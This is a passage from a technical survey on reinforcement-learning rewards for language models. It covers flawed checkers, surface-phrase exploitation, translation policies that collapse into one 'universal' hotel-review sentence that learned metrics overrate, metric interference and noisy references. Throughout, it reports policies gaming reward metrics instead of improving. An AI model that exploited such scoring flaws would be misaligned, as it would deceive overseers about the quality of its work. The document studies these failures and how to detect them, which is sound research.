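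The researchers then repeated the OLMo experiment with 51 three-word phrases, each of which had appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. For each phrase, they calculated how much higher or lower than average a perfect checker would grade the answers containing it. Four of the results show the pattern.

| Accepted phrase | Share of answers before training | Average true advantage | Correct after training |
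|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The phrase "Reason step by" came from the prompt, which the policy learned to repeat instead of answering. "Let me verify" was about half as common and was also associated with worse answers, but it disappeared as the policy learned arithmetic. "Add the first" was even rarer at first, but it spread because it appeared in correct solutions.

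The covariance rule helps explain these results, though Egashira and colleagues don't use it. An answer with an accepted phrase always earned a reward of 1. At the start, about 20% of answers were correct, so an answer with the phrase earned about 0.8 more than the others on average. Once 90% of answers were correct, it earned only 0.1 more. A common phrase could spread while this advantage was still large, but a rare one might not spread before the advantage shrank unless learning the task also made the phrase more common.

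The flaw's effect also depends on how often the checker makes the mistake. When it accepted wrong answers containing "python" only half the time, the policies didn't exploit the flaw, and training went almost as well as with a perfect checker. At 80%, the Qwen model began to collapse but started recovering after about 100 steps. The 50% result also fits the rule. If answers with "python" are nearly always wrong and the checker accepts half of them, their average reward is about 0.5. That is higher than the average for other answers at first, but lower once more than half of the other answers are correct. An instruction-trained Qwen model never wrote "python", so the flaw had no effect on it.

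Using a perfect checker at every tenth step mostly repaired the damage from the "Certainly" flaw, but preventing the collapse with "python" required one at every second step. In most cases, the models kept writing the word the flawed checker accepted and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### Habits that the references don't contain

"Certainly" also spread in Chang and colleagues' experiments, where no one had planted a flaw. After training on BLEU, the smaller Qwen model began about half of its answers with the word and the larger one began 27.1% with it, though it was rare in the references. When trained with the reward model instead, the smaller model began 70.6% of its answers with "Sure!" and the larger one 35.2%. Both openings were rare in the untrained Qwen models and in all the Llama models.

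The policies can't have copied this habit from the references, and BLEU provides almost no direct incentive for it, since an unmatched word usually lowers the score slightly. But the habit could still spread through the covariance rule. The untrained models often ignored the prompt or produced unrelated text. If answers that began with "Certainly!" were more likely to do what the prompt asked, they would score higher on average despite the extra word. This would be the kind of accidental association that Soubki and colleagues simulated, but neither group tested this explanation on these models.

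A new habit alone doesn't show that a model is imitating its references. Comparing how often the habit appears in the starting model's answers, the references and the trained model's answers helps identify the cause. If a heading is rare in the starting model's answers but common in the references and the trained model's answers, the model probably copied it. A phrase that is common only in the trained model's answers needs another explanation.

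### Detecting surface imitation

One direct test for this imitation is to reword the answers and score them again. Suppose the average reward rises from 0.30 to 0.50 during training. Another model rewords the answers from before and after training without changing their meaning, and their average rewards become 0.25 and 0.36. The gain has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.11, so 45% of it depended on the original wording. Gupta and Joshi report that 43% of the gain in reward disappeared after rephrasing in a similar test of a model that graded individual steps of reasoning.

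The test needs care with lexical rewards, because rewording lowers the BLEU score of a good answer too. Scoring both sets of answers after rewording partly corrects for this. The rewording model may also fix mistakes or remove useful formatting, so someone should check a sample by hand. A large drop in score shows that the reward depended on wording, but it doesn't show that the answers were bad.

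An independent judge, one that supplied none of the training rewards, can help answer that question. It should grade how well an answer meets the request, not how closely it matches the reference. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, policies trained with a strong judge and a fixed set of criteria seemed to improve by those criteria, but judges working without the criteria preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. Independent judges can also have their own surface preferences. GPT-4 gave high ratings to the 710-word answers that people disliked, so people should make some of the comparisons.

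Even human raters will miss a habit if the experiment hides it. In the human comparison of BLEU and the reward model, Chang and colleagues removed openings such as "Certainly!" so that raters couldn't guess which model had written an answer. This made the comparison fairer, but it meant the ratings couldn't show whether people found the openings annoying.

Length is the easiest feature to track. A rising average length is ambiguous because better answers may need more words, so it is more informative to check whether longer answers score higher within each GRPO group and whether the independent judge also prefers them. The same checks work for headings, opening phrases and other features that a program can count. If $f$ is the fraction of answers with a feature, multiplying $f(1-f)$ by the average difference in reward between answers with and without it gives a rough warning before the feature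 has spread.

These checks have to continue throughout training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and tended to take longer when the bias was less related to the task. Soubki and colleagues recommend tracking unwanted traits at every stage. They suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward when a trait begins to grow, though they haven't tested this. A penalty on headings would also lower the scores of answers that need them.

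## What happened when machine translation was trained on its own metrics

Machine translation has the longest record of training on reference-matching rewards. Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, note that fine-tuning a system on the metric later used to evaluate it was standard practice even before the field adopted neural networks. Scores often rose without any clear gain in quality, and in the worst cases the system stopped translating. This happened even though translation should suit such training well, since the source text largely determines what a good translation has to say.

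### Minimum risk training

The best-known method is minimum risk training. It starts from a loss $\Delta(y, y^*)$ that grows as translation $y$ departs from the reference $y^*$, such as 1 minus the BLEU score. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, define the risk as the policy's expected loss, added up over all training pairs:

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,\, y^*)} \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \Delta(y, y^*).$$

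Minimizing this risk is the same as maximizing the average reward, if the reward is $r(y) = -\Delta(y, y^*)$.

No computer can sum over every possible translation. In practice, the policy generates a small set $S$ of candidates for each source sentence, often between 5 and 20, and the method rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1:

$$Q(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y' \in S} \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}.$$

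The exponent $\alpha$ determines how much the original probabilities count. If two candidates have probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2 with $\alpha = 1$, and about 0.67 and 0.33 with $\alpha = 0.5$. Writing $\bar r$ for the weighted average reward in the set, the update is

$$\alpha \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

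If the two candidates have rewards of 0.5 and 0.8, and $\alpha = 1$, the weighted average is 0.56, so the update makes the first less likely and the second more likely. GRPO is similar, but it weights all the samples equally and divides by the standard deviation.

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* that using a small set of candidates changes what the training optimizes. In their counterexample, the policy has three possible outputs with probabilities $\theta$, $2\theta^2$ and $1 - \theta - 2\theta^2$, and rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5. The average reward is highest at $\theta = 0.25$, but training with two candidates at a time settles near $\theta = 0.295$. This lowers the average reward only slightly, from 0.5625 to 0.5605.

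### Google's 2016 system

In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) first trained their system on reference translations and then refined it with reinforcement learning. BLEU works poorly on single sentences, so they used a variant called GLEU as the reward. GLEU counts matching sequences of one to four words, calculates them as a share of all such sequences in the output and as a share of those in the reference, and takes the smaller share. To stabilize training, they kept the supervised objective with a small weight, usually 0.017.

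Reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score of a single English–French model from 38.95 to 39.92. For English–German, the score fell from 24.67 to 24.60, although it had risen by about 0.4 on the data used to monitor training. The researchers then combined eight English–French models and asked people fluent in both languages to rate 500 translations from 0 to 6.

| English–French system | BLEU | Human rating |
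|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |

Wu and colleagues suggest three reasons why the ratings didn't rise: the sample was small, a gain of 0.81 BLEU may be too small for raters to notice, and BLEU may not match what people value. The table gives the last reason some support. The neural system without reinforcement learning beat the phrase-based one by 3.35 BLEU and 0.59 rating points. At that rate, another 0.81 BLEU would have added about 0.14 to the rating. This comparison is rough, but it suggests that BLEU points gained by training on the metric raised ratings less than points gained by building a better system.

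Some of the BLEU gain could also be achieved by adjusting how the system chose its output, to correct its bias toward short translations and penalize it for leaving parts of the source untranslated. Without these adjustments, reinforcement learning added 1.7 BLEU on the English–French development data (30.3 to 32.0). With the best adjustments, it added 0.8 (31.4 to 32.2). Wu and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning had already taught the model to cover the whole source sentence. That is a real improvement, but the adjustments achieved much of it without further training.

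Wu and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data because the human ratings cast doubt on whether it improved anything except BLEU.

### Did the reward matter at all?

Choshen and colleagues doubted whether such gains came from the reward at all. They fine-tuned a German–English system with a BLEU-based reward, and its score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, the score rose to 30.72.

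A constant reward carries no information about quality, but it can still change the policy. Each update makes the sampled words more likely. Over many samples these changes would cancel out, but training draws only a few samples in each context, and most of them are words already likely under the policy. Those words usually gain probability, so the distribution becomes sharper. In the run with the BLEU reward, the average entropy of the next-word distributions, a measure of how spread out they are, fell from 3.45 to 2.82. Choshen and colleagues argue that this sharpening may account for much of the improvement credited to rewards.

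They also doubted that the training could correct serious mistakes. In a simulation with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens, the best token became the most probable within 100,000 steps only if it had started as the second most probable. In the real system, when the correct token wasn't the most probable, it ranked below third about half the time. The policy would seldom sample such a token, so it could seldom learn to prefer it.

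*Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Kiegeland and Kreutzer, 2021) repeated the test in two settings. In one, the model had already learned from the data used for reinforcement learning, while in the other it had learned from text in a different domain and had to adapt. The table gives BLEU scores.

| Training | Familiar data | New domain |
|---|---|---|
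| None (starting model) | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU minus the average of past rewards | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| BLEU, minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |

In the new domain, the constant reward sharpened the distributions more than any other method but didn't improve BLEU, while informative rewards raised it by up to 6.7 points. On familiar data there was little left to learn, which may be why Choshen and colleagues saw no difference between the two rewards.

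Subtracting the average reward helped because BLEU is never negative. Without the subtraction, training makes even a bad translation slightly more likely. Minimum risk training also compares each translation's reward with the average, and it used five samples per sentence, while the other methods used one. GRPO subtracts the group average too, so giving every answer the same reward would have no effect.

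This evidence largely settles whether the reward can matter. It doesn't show that the translations improved, because both groups measured success with BLEU, which was also the reward.

### BLEURT as the reward

A metric trained on human ratings might seem to solve the problem. Shu and colleagues tested this with BLEURT on four language pairs. For each source sentence, their system generated ten candidates by beam search, which looks for the most probable translations. BLEURT picked out the best candidate $y_b$ and the worst candidate $y_w$, and training minimized

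$$\max\big(0,\; m - s_\theta(y_b) + s_\theta(y_w)\big),$$

where $s_\theta$ is the score that the policy itself gives a translation and $m$ is a margin. The loss is zero once the policy prefers the better candidate by at least that margin. This method ranks candidates and is not a policy gradient like GRPO, but it also teaches the policy to favor whatever the metric favors.

| Language pair | BLEU before | BLEU after | BLEURT before | BLEURT after |
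|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 30.21 | 28.94 | 0.167 | 0.195 |
| Romanian–English | 34.11 | 34.17 | 0.069 | 0.077 |
| Russian–English | 34.20 | 33.07 | 0.086 | 0.155 |
| Japanese–English | 28.81 | 20.75 | 0.154 | 0.202 |

Human raters found the trained Japanese–English model about as good as the starting model, even though it scored eight BLEU points lower, a loss that would normally suggest a broken system. They preferred the trained model's coverage (how much of the meaning it kept) for 22% of sentences and the starting model's for 20%. On adequacy (faithfulness to the meaning), they preferred the trained model for 26% and the starting model for 29%. Most of the other sentences were ties. BLEU fell because training had reworded a large part of each sentence. The two models' translations differed by about 12 tokens on average, in a test set whose sentences averaged about 26 words.

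The evidence that training on BLEURT improved coverage is weaker than Shu and colleagues suggest. They see a clear improvement in the BLEURT-trained model's 23% to 17% win when they pooled three language pairs. With 50 sentences per pair, that lead is about nine sentences out of 150 and could be chance. The raters also worked mainly from the reference, since few of them could be expected to know the source language. On adequacy, a model trained on a smoothed version of BLEU beat the starting model by more (26% to 16%) than the BLEURT-trained model did (24% to 22%).

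The researchers also examined 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply while smoothed BLEU fell. They judged 25 better than before, 10 about the same and 5 worse. They also noticed a weakness in BLEURT, which sometimes gave very different scores to two translations that differed only in a rare surname.

### The same hotel review for hundreds of sentences

Two years later, Yan and colleagues found a much worse outcome. They trained small translation systems on references, then applied minimum risk training with 12 candidates per sentence, using a different metric in each run. The table shows how the scores changed for English-to-German translation. A fall of more than 100% means a positive score became negative.

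| Metric used as the reward | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | −14.8% | −3.0% | +1.7% | +13.4% |
| BLEURT | −100% | −107% | +15.0% | −435% |

The BLEURT-trained policy often produced text unrelated to the source sentence. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, it produced the same clumsy German praise of a hotel's location and staff. For another 386, it produced a version that differed only in one capital letter. BLEURT scored the hotel text 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.90 against the reference "a". Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal translation because it scores well against any reference.

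A second metric, BARTScore, failed in a similar way. It rates a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, and the German–English policy trained on BARTScore often just repeated "Mallorca!".

This kind of failure occurs when the policy produces bad text and the metric scores it highly. Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the translation training data, which made such sentences easy for the policy to generate. They suspect that BLEURT scored these sentences too highly because its own training data came partly from the same collections, with many synthetic examples added. They attribute BARTScore's failure to its design, since a metric based on probability tends to give higher scores to text that is easy to generate. These explanations are plausible, but confirming the role of the hotel reviews in the translation data would require an experiment without them.

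The collapse also depended on the direction of translation. When Yan and colleagues trained on BLEURT for translation into English, the other metrics stayed fairly steady. Shu and colleagues tested only translation into English, which probably helps explain their milder results. Training length may matter too. BLEURT peaked after 100 to 550 steps in the three runs into English and after 1,400 to 5,750 steps in the three runs out of English. The longer runs gave those policies more time to learn to exploit its flaws.

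Yan and colleagues tested two repairs. The first adds the ordinary supervised loss on the reference:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{risk}} + (1 - \lambda)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}.$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.4 or 0.6, BLEU and BERTScore held steady while the learned metrics rose. The supervised loss prevents the collapse because it becomes very large if the policy puts nearly all its probability on a hotel review. Stopping early was another option, because before the collapse, training on BLEURT alone had raised the learned metrics further than the mixed loss did, though it lowered BLEU and BERTScore somewhat.

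The second repair combines BLEURT with another metric, so that a bad translation has to score well on both to earn a high reward. Pairing it with either BERTScore or COMET stopped the repetition, and the outputs became as varied across the test set as the reference translations. The pairing with COMET also raised the COMET score by about 14.5%, slightly more than training on COMET alone. However, the evidence for both repairs comes from other automatic metrics, which could share flaws.

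### Three rewards for a modern language model

*MT-R1-Zero* (Feng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on 13,130 examples of English–Chinese translation in both directions. The policy had to write its reasoning and then the translation, and a correctly formatted output also earned points for quality. The quality reward was BLEU in the first version, COMETKiwi in the second, and the sum of the two in the third. COMETKiwi is a learned metric that compares the translation with the source text and uses no reference. The researchers then evaluated the policies with both metrics and with XCOMET, a learned metric that uses a reference. The table shows the results for translation into Chinese.

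| Model and reward | BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 15.90 | 52.05 | 67.13 |
| 3B, BLEU | 33.70 | 60.58 | 65.67 |
| 3B, COMETKiwi | 24.32 | 69.75 | 76.92 |
| 3B, both | 36.27 | 65.05 | 72.10 |
| 7B, before training | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 |
| 7B, BLEU | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 |
| 7B, COMETKiwi | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 |
| 7B, both | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 |

Training the smaller model on BLEU more than doubled its BLEU score, but its XCOMET score fell by 1.5 points. XCOMET didn't fall consistently, though. For translation into English, it rose from 76.76 to 81.69 for the smaller model and fell from 84.99 to 82.12 for the larger one. A large gain in BLEU is therefore weak evidence of improvement on a stronger metric.

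Surprisingly, training on BLEU and COMETKiwi together gave a higher BLEU score than training on BLEU alone, for both models and in both translation directions. One possible reason is that BLEU is noisy on single sentences. Adding COMETKiwi may have pushed the policy toward accurate translations, which also tend to share more words with the reference.

The COMETKiwi reward had the opposite effect on the 7-billion-parameter model, lowering BLEU by eight points and raising XCOMET by almost ten. The model's XCOMET score exceeded the 78.24 scored by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much more capable model overall. XCOMET belongs to the same family of metrics as COMETKiwi, so it may simply give high scores to the same kinds of translation, although Feng and colleagues treat it as independent support for this reward.

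### Why a second metric may not expose the problem

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) defines metric interference as using the same metric, or a related one, both to improve a system and to evaluate it. Developers usually try to avoid this by evaluating with a metric that wasn't used in training. That works only if the two metrics don't make the same mistakes, but most learned translation metrics have similar designs and training data.

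Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, checked the precaution against human judgment. They had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 translations of each text and used a metric to select one, without training a policy. For metrics that need a reference, they used the other translations as substitutes and selected the consensus answer. They compared the results with greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step.

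Across 14 language pairs, using the learned metric MetricX to select translations raised the average XCOMET score from 82.3 to 85.5 and the average COMETKiwi score from 76.8 to 79.0, although neither of these metrics was used in the selection. Human raters marked the errors in translations of 400 texts for each of six language pairs. They generally found the translations selected with a single learned metric no better than those from greedy decoding, and in several cases significantly worse.

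Accuracy fell the most, while fluency often improved for widely spoken languages. In one Chinese example, a buyer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller replies that it hasn't but can go out in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET both selected a fluent English translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. Earlier studies had found that selecting translations with one metric improved human ratings. Kovacs and colleagues suspect that those gains came from better fluency, and modern models are already fluent.

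The drop in BLEU from 26.4 to 18.1 when MetricX was used for selection was a warning sign. But BLEU had also fallen by eight points in Shu and colleagues' Japanese–English experiment, where raters saw little harm. A drop in BLEU is therefore a reason to have people read the translations, but it doesn't show by itself that they got worse.

The most successful method combined many metrics, including some that count shared words. It ranked the candidate translations by each metric and chose the one with the best average rank. Each metric has its own errors, and averaging the ranks limits their influence. Human raters found the chosen translations significantly better than those from greedy decoding, but only one person rated each translation, so the differences for individual language pairs are uncertain.

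Pombal and colleagues compared COMET with chrF, a metric that counts shared character sequences, on individual sentences translated between English and Chinese. When one model was larger than the other, the metrics agreed on which translation was better for more than 70% of sentences. When COMET had chosen the translations from 20 candidates, the metrics agreed for about 63%. Sentences with no change in chrF still gained almost two COMET points, a difference that would normally mean people prefer the higher-scoring system 95% of the time. Selecting with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, but by less.

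The same distortion appeared when metric scores were compared with human scores from WMT24, the field's annual competition in 2024, where one system had chosen its translations with COMET. Language models used as judges were also affected. When a judge called Prometheus 2 selected Chinese–English translations, the average rating it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while the COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

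Neither of these studies used reinforcement learning, which could have smaller or larger effects. Pombal and colleagues expect interference to be weaker when a metric influences a model only through training. They found this when they used metrics to select training data. Each metric was still biased toward the model trained on the data it selected, but most metrics scored models trained on selected data above a model trained on random data. However, selecting existing translations is a mild intervention. Choosing the best of 128 outputs is limited to what the model already writes, whereas reinforcement learning can keep shifting the policy toward a flaw until almost every output contains it, as happened with the hotel reviews.

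Pombal and colleagues propose correcting the inflated scores with a method called MintAdjust. It learns how a metric normally relates to several others on systems that never used that metric. It then uses an affected system's scores on the other metrics to predict the score it should have received. On the WMT24 data, this ranked systems and translations more accurately than leading metrics for most language pairs. The method can't correct a flaw that all the metrics share.

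### Training without a reference

*Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, March 2026) dropped the reference and used a metric that compares the translation directly with the source. This could avoid the problems of matching a reference, and it would help with the many languages that have few reference translations, but it led to other failures.

The base reward was a version of MetricX that scores translations from −25 (worst) to 0 (best) using the source text but no reference translation. In one example, it rated several attempts to translate an English sentence about safety in gymnastics into Chinese. A Korean translation scored −2.36, and an English paraphrase of the source scored −3.08. The best score, −2.05, went to a Chinese version with an invented clause about athletes not having to worry about safety. During training, policies learned to exploit such scoring errors, and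 some repeated the source sentence.

Liu and colleagues added two checks. A language detector looks for the right language, after another program has masked any passages that mix languages. A word aligner then pairs words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation. If $P$ is the share of the translation's words that have a partner and $R$ is the share of the source's words that do, the reward is

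$$r = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if the language is wrong,} \\ r_{\text{MetricX}} + 20 \cdot \dfrac{2PR}{P+R} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Invented material lowers $P$ and omissions lower $R$. Both checks are necessary because a copy of the source would have perfect word alignment. Liu and colleagues report that models trained with this reward, WALAR, clearly outperformed LLaMAX, a strong open multilingual model, across 1,414 language directions.

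BLEU would have given the Korean and English outputs low scores against a Chinese reference, because they share almost no words with it. But a reference isn't enough if the comparison is not sensitive to the error, as the mixing of Tibetan and Chinese under an embedding reward showed.

### What carries over to other long answers

Reference matching suits translation because the source determines most of the content, and a 25-word sentence leaves little room for a different approach. An explanation or a plan leaves much more room, so a metric that stops reflecting quality in translation will probably do so sooner on long answers.

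Learned metrics also limit how much text they can score. The version of BLEURT that Shu and colleagues used accepts at most 128 tokens, and Kovacs and colleagues report limits of 512 for COMET models and 1,024 for MetricX. If a program truncates a longer answer to fit, nothing the policy writes after the cutoff affects its reward.

The hotel reviews suggest an easy way to test any reward that compares an answer with a reference, which is to score the policy's answers against references for unrelated questions. The scores should fall sharply. If they stay high, the policy may have found something like a universal translation. PrefBERT, which was built much like BLEURT, would be a good candidate.

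The fixes carry over less reliably to free-form answers. Adding the supervised loss keeps a policy from drifting into nonsense, but it also pulls the policy toward the reference's wording. This does little harm in translation, but more when a good answer could take a different approach. Combining metrics helped in all three translation studies that tried it, but Chang and colleagues got slightly worse results from training on a mixture of BLEU and a reward model than from training on BLEU alone. A combination may reduce the effect of a single metric's flaws without helping the policy learn anything more.

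The lesson about evaluation applies most directly. Many studies of long answers use one language model as the judge during training and another to grade the results, and the two may share preferences, as COMETKiwi and XCOMET do. Few long answers come with an independent test like the one Wei and colleagues had for software patches, so people who know the subject well enough to notice mistakes in fluent prose have to read at least some of the answers.

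## Wrong and noisy reference answers

A checker that never misjudges a match still gives wrong rewards if the reference is wrong. Audits have found many wrong references, but studies of how they affect training seem to contradict one another.

### Kinds of faulty reference

The table gives an invented example of each main fault and the answers that a strict equivalence judge would reward.

| Fault | Question and reference | Answers that earn the reward |
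|---|---|---|
| False | "In what year did the war end?" has the reference "1658", but it ended in 1648 | Those with the wrong year |
| Incomplete | "Solve x² = 4" has the reference "2" | Those that leave out −2 |
| Out of date | "Who is the mayor?" has the name of a mayor who left office last year | Those that name the former mayor |
| Ambiguous question | "What does a ticket cost?" has the price without the booking fee | Those that also leave out the fee |
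| Answer to another question | "Who signed the treaty?" has the reference "1648" | Almost none |

If a long reference omits a relevant fact, a graded reward such as BLEU lowers the score of an answer that includes it, while a judge that looks only for the reference's key points ignores the addition. A reference that answers a different question also does more harm under a graded reward. A judge would reject every sampled answer, so the policy wouldn't change. BLEU or embedding similarity would still give slightly different scores, such as 0.02 and 0.03, and GRPO would scale these meaningless differences up to advantages of the usual size.

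A checker's mistake often depends on how an answer is written, so the policy can learn to write the same answer in another form. This doesn't help when the reference itself is wrong. If the correct answer is 1648 but the reference is 1658, no rewording of the correct answer will match. The error also recurs every time training returns to the prompt, whereas an inconsistent judge may grade the answer correctly the next time.

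A more accurate judge makes a false reference more harmful. Suppose the correct answer is 1648, the reference is 1658, and the policy always gives one of the two. A judge that correctly decides whether an answer matches the reference 90% of the time accepts 10% of the true answers and 90% of the false ones, so $J = 1 - 0.9 - 0.9 = -0.8$. A perfect judge lowers $J$ to −1. If the policy also makes other mistakes, a perfect judge's $J$ on this prompt is minus the share of wrong answers that repeat the reference's error, which is zero if the policy never makes that error.

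### How common such errors are

Error rates vary between tasks. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of human judgments of individual steps in mathematical reasoning.

Database queries have a much higher error rate. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 600 random training examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with reference queries in the database language SQL. One author proposed corrections and revised them until another approved them. They corrected 372 examples, or 62%. Another group had already corrected 161 of 498 examples from BIRD's test data. These rates may be unusually high because a query has to fit both an ambiguous question and the details of a particular database.

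In mathematics, Zhu and Kang examined problems on which a Qwen model's answers had been marked wrong. Using GPT-5 Pro, they found that the references for 9.0% of these problems lacked at least one valid answer. In total, 16.4% of the answers marked wrong were right, because either the reference was incomplete or the grading failed to recognize an equivalent answer. These percentages probably overstate the rate in the whole collection, since a reference is more likely to be faulty when a model disagrees with it.

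None of these audits covers long explanations or advice. The closest evidence on longer text comes from translation. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) analyzes the WMT competitions of 2022 to 2024, in which annotators marked errors in the human references as well as in the systems' translations. Depending on the year and language pair, between 19% and 87% of the reference segments had at least one marked error, with a median of 40.5%. Many of the errors were minor or stylistic, and part of the range reflects differences in how the annotators worked. When ranked alongside the systems' translations, the references came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024.

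A longer reference answer is more likely to contain an error. If 2% of claims are false and the errors are independent, a reference with 20 claims has a 33% chance of containing at least one. An audit of long references would therefore need to count false claims, not just references with errors.

### Errors that the policy can match

The effect of a wrong reference depends on whether the policy ever gives the same answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong reference inactive if the policy never produces it and active if it sometimes does. An inactive error wastes the prompt because every sampled answer scores zero, while an active error causes training to reinforce the mistake. If one answer in a group of eight matches the wrong reference, it gets an advantage of +2.65, while the other seven, including any correct ones,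 get −0.38.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 800 mathematics problems and made some of the references wrong. Inactive errors were text that the model was unlikely to write, and active errors were wrong answers that it had just produced. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and on three tests of science and general knowledge.

| Wrong references | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other tests, inactive | Other tests, active |
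|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

Before training, the model scored 24.8 in mathematics and 27.7 on the other tests. When only 80 of the 800 references were correct, training still improved it a great deal if the errors were inactive, but left it worse than before if they were active. When 30% to 70% of the references were wrong, scores under the two kinds of error differed by less than two points in mathematics but by five to eight points on the other tests. The active condition is harsher than a real dataset because the references kept changing to follow the model's latest mistakes.

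Zhu and Kang used fixed references instead. They took seemingly wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had given earlier, removed those that turned out to be right, and trained the same model with the rest as references. Compared with training on correct references, average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks was 1.5 points lower when 10% of the references were wrong and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. With only wrong references, the model received 149% more reward during training than with correct ones, because it already tended to make these mistakes. It still did no better on the benchmarks than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

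Random references can do even more damage. When Zhu and Kang replaced every reference with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, the model became worse than before training. A policy will occasionally match such a reference by chance, and in a group of 16 answers a single match gets an advantage of +3.87. These accidental matches may have taught the policy to guess, with no correct references to correct this. In Yang and colleagues' inactive condition, by contrast, accidental matches were very unlikely and at least a tenth of the references stayed correct.

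### Why the studies seem to disagree

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found that reinforcement learning can tolerate many incorrect rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and reversed the rewards for a random share of the questions, so that wrong answers to those questions earned 1 and correct answers earned 0. Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 72.02% with 40% of questions reversed, compared with 75.85% with none reversed, but training failed when 50% were reversed.

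Unlike a wrong reference, reversed rewards don't favor any particular mistake, because they reward all mistakes equally. Nothing in a question indicates whether its rewards will be reversed, so correct answers still get more reward on average, with $J = 1 - 0.4 - 0.4 = 0.2$. The reversals also had little chance to repeat. The published results cover about 150 steps with a batch size of 128, which is at most 19,200 questions from a set of 57,000, so most questions probably came up no more than once. In contrast, Zhu and Kang's model went through its wrong references three times.

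The choice of benchmark also made the errors look less harmful. The model scored only about 5% on MATH-500 before training, but Lv and colleagues raised this to a peak of 70.21% by rewarding phrases such as "First, I need to" without checking any answers. Correct rewards raised the peak by only another 5.6 points, and reversing 40% of them lowered it by 3.8 points. Comparing peak scores is rough, but it suggests that the reversals removed much of the benefit of checking answers.

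The starting model also matters. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when 30% of questions were reversed, even though a $J$ of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. Lv and colleagues blame Llama's weaker reasoning, which also led to poor results without reversals. Similarly, *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that models tolerate faulty rewards better on tasks that suit their existing abilities.

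Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found the same difference when they replaced some references with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. On mathematics and science, Qwen models still improved with 70% of the references wrong, while Llama models did noticeably worse once half were wrong. In mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost as fast with wrong references as with correct ones. Llama was probably memorizing answers instead of learning to work them out, since in a separate experiment with only eight correct examples, many of its correct answers came with reasoning that didn't support them.

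The Qwen result seems to contradict Zhu and Kang's, but the two groups measured success differently. A model can improve a lot over its starting point and still fall several points short of one trained on correct references. Rahman and colleagues also kept only problems the model had solved at least once in 16 attempts, so it could already produce a correct answer to each one.

Zhu and Kang ran the most realistic test, using errors that people had made by accident. They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on either the original or the corrected version of the 600 BIRD examples. Accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower with the original version. Training went through the examples ten times, so each wrong query could affect training repeatedly.

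### What may differ for long answers

These experiments mostly used short answers or queries that a program could check. A long reference is rarely entirely wrong. One false date among twenty correct claims changes a similarity score only slightly, and good answers still score higher for matching the other claims. However, almost any answer partly matches a long reference, so a false long reference will probably still affect training, unlike a false short answer that no response matches.

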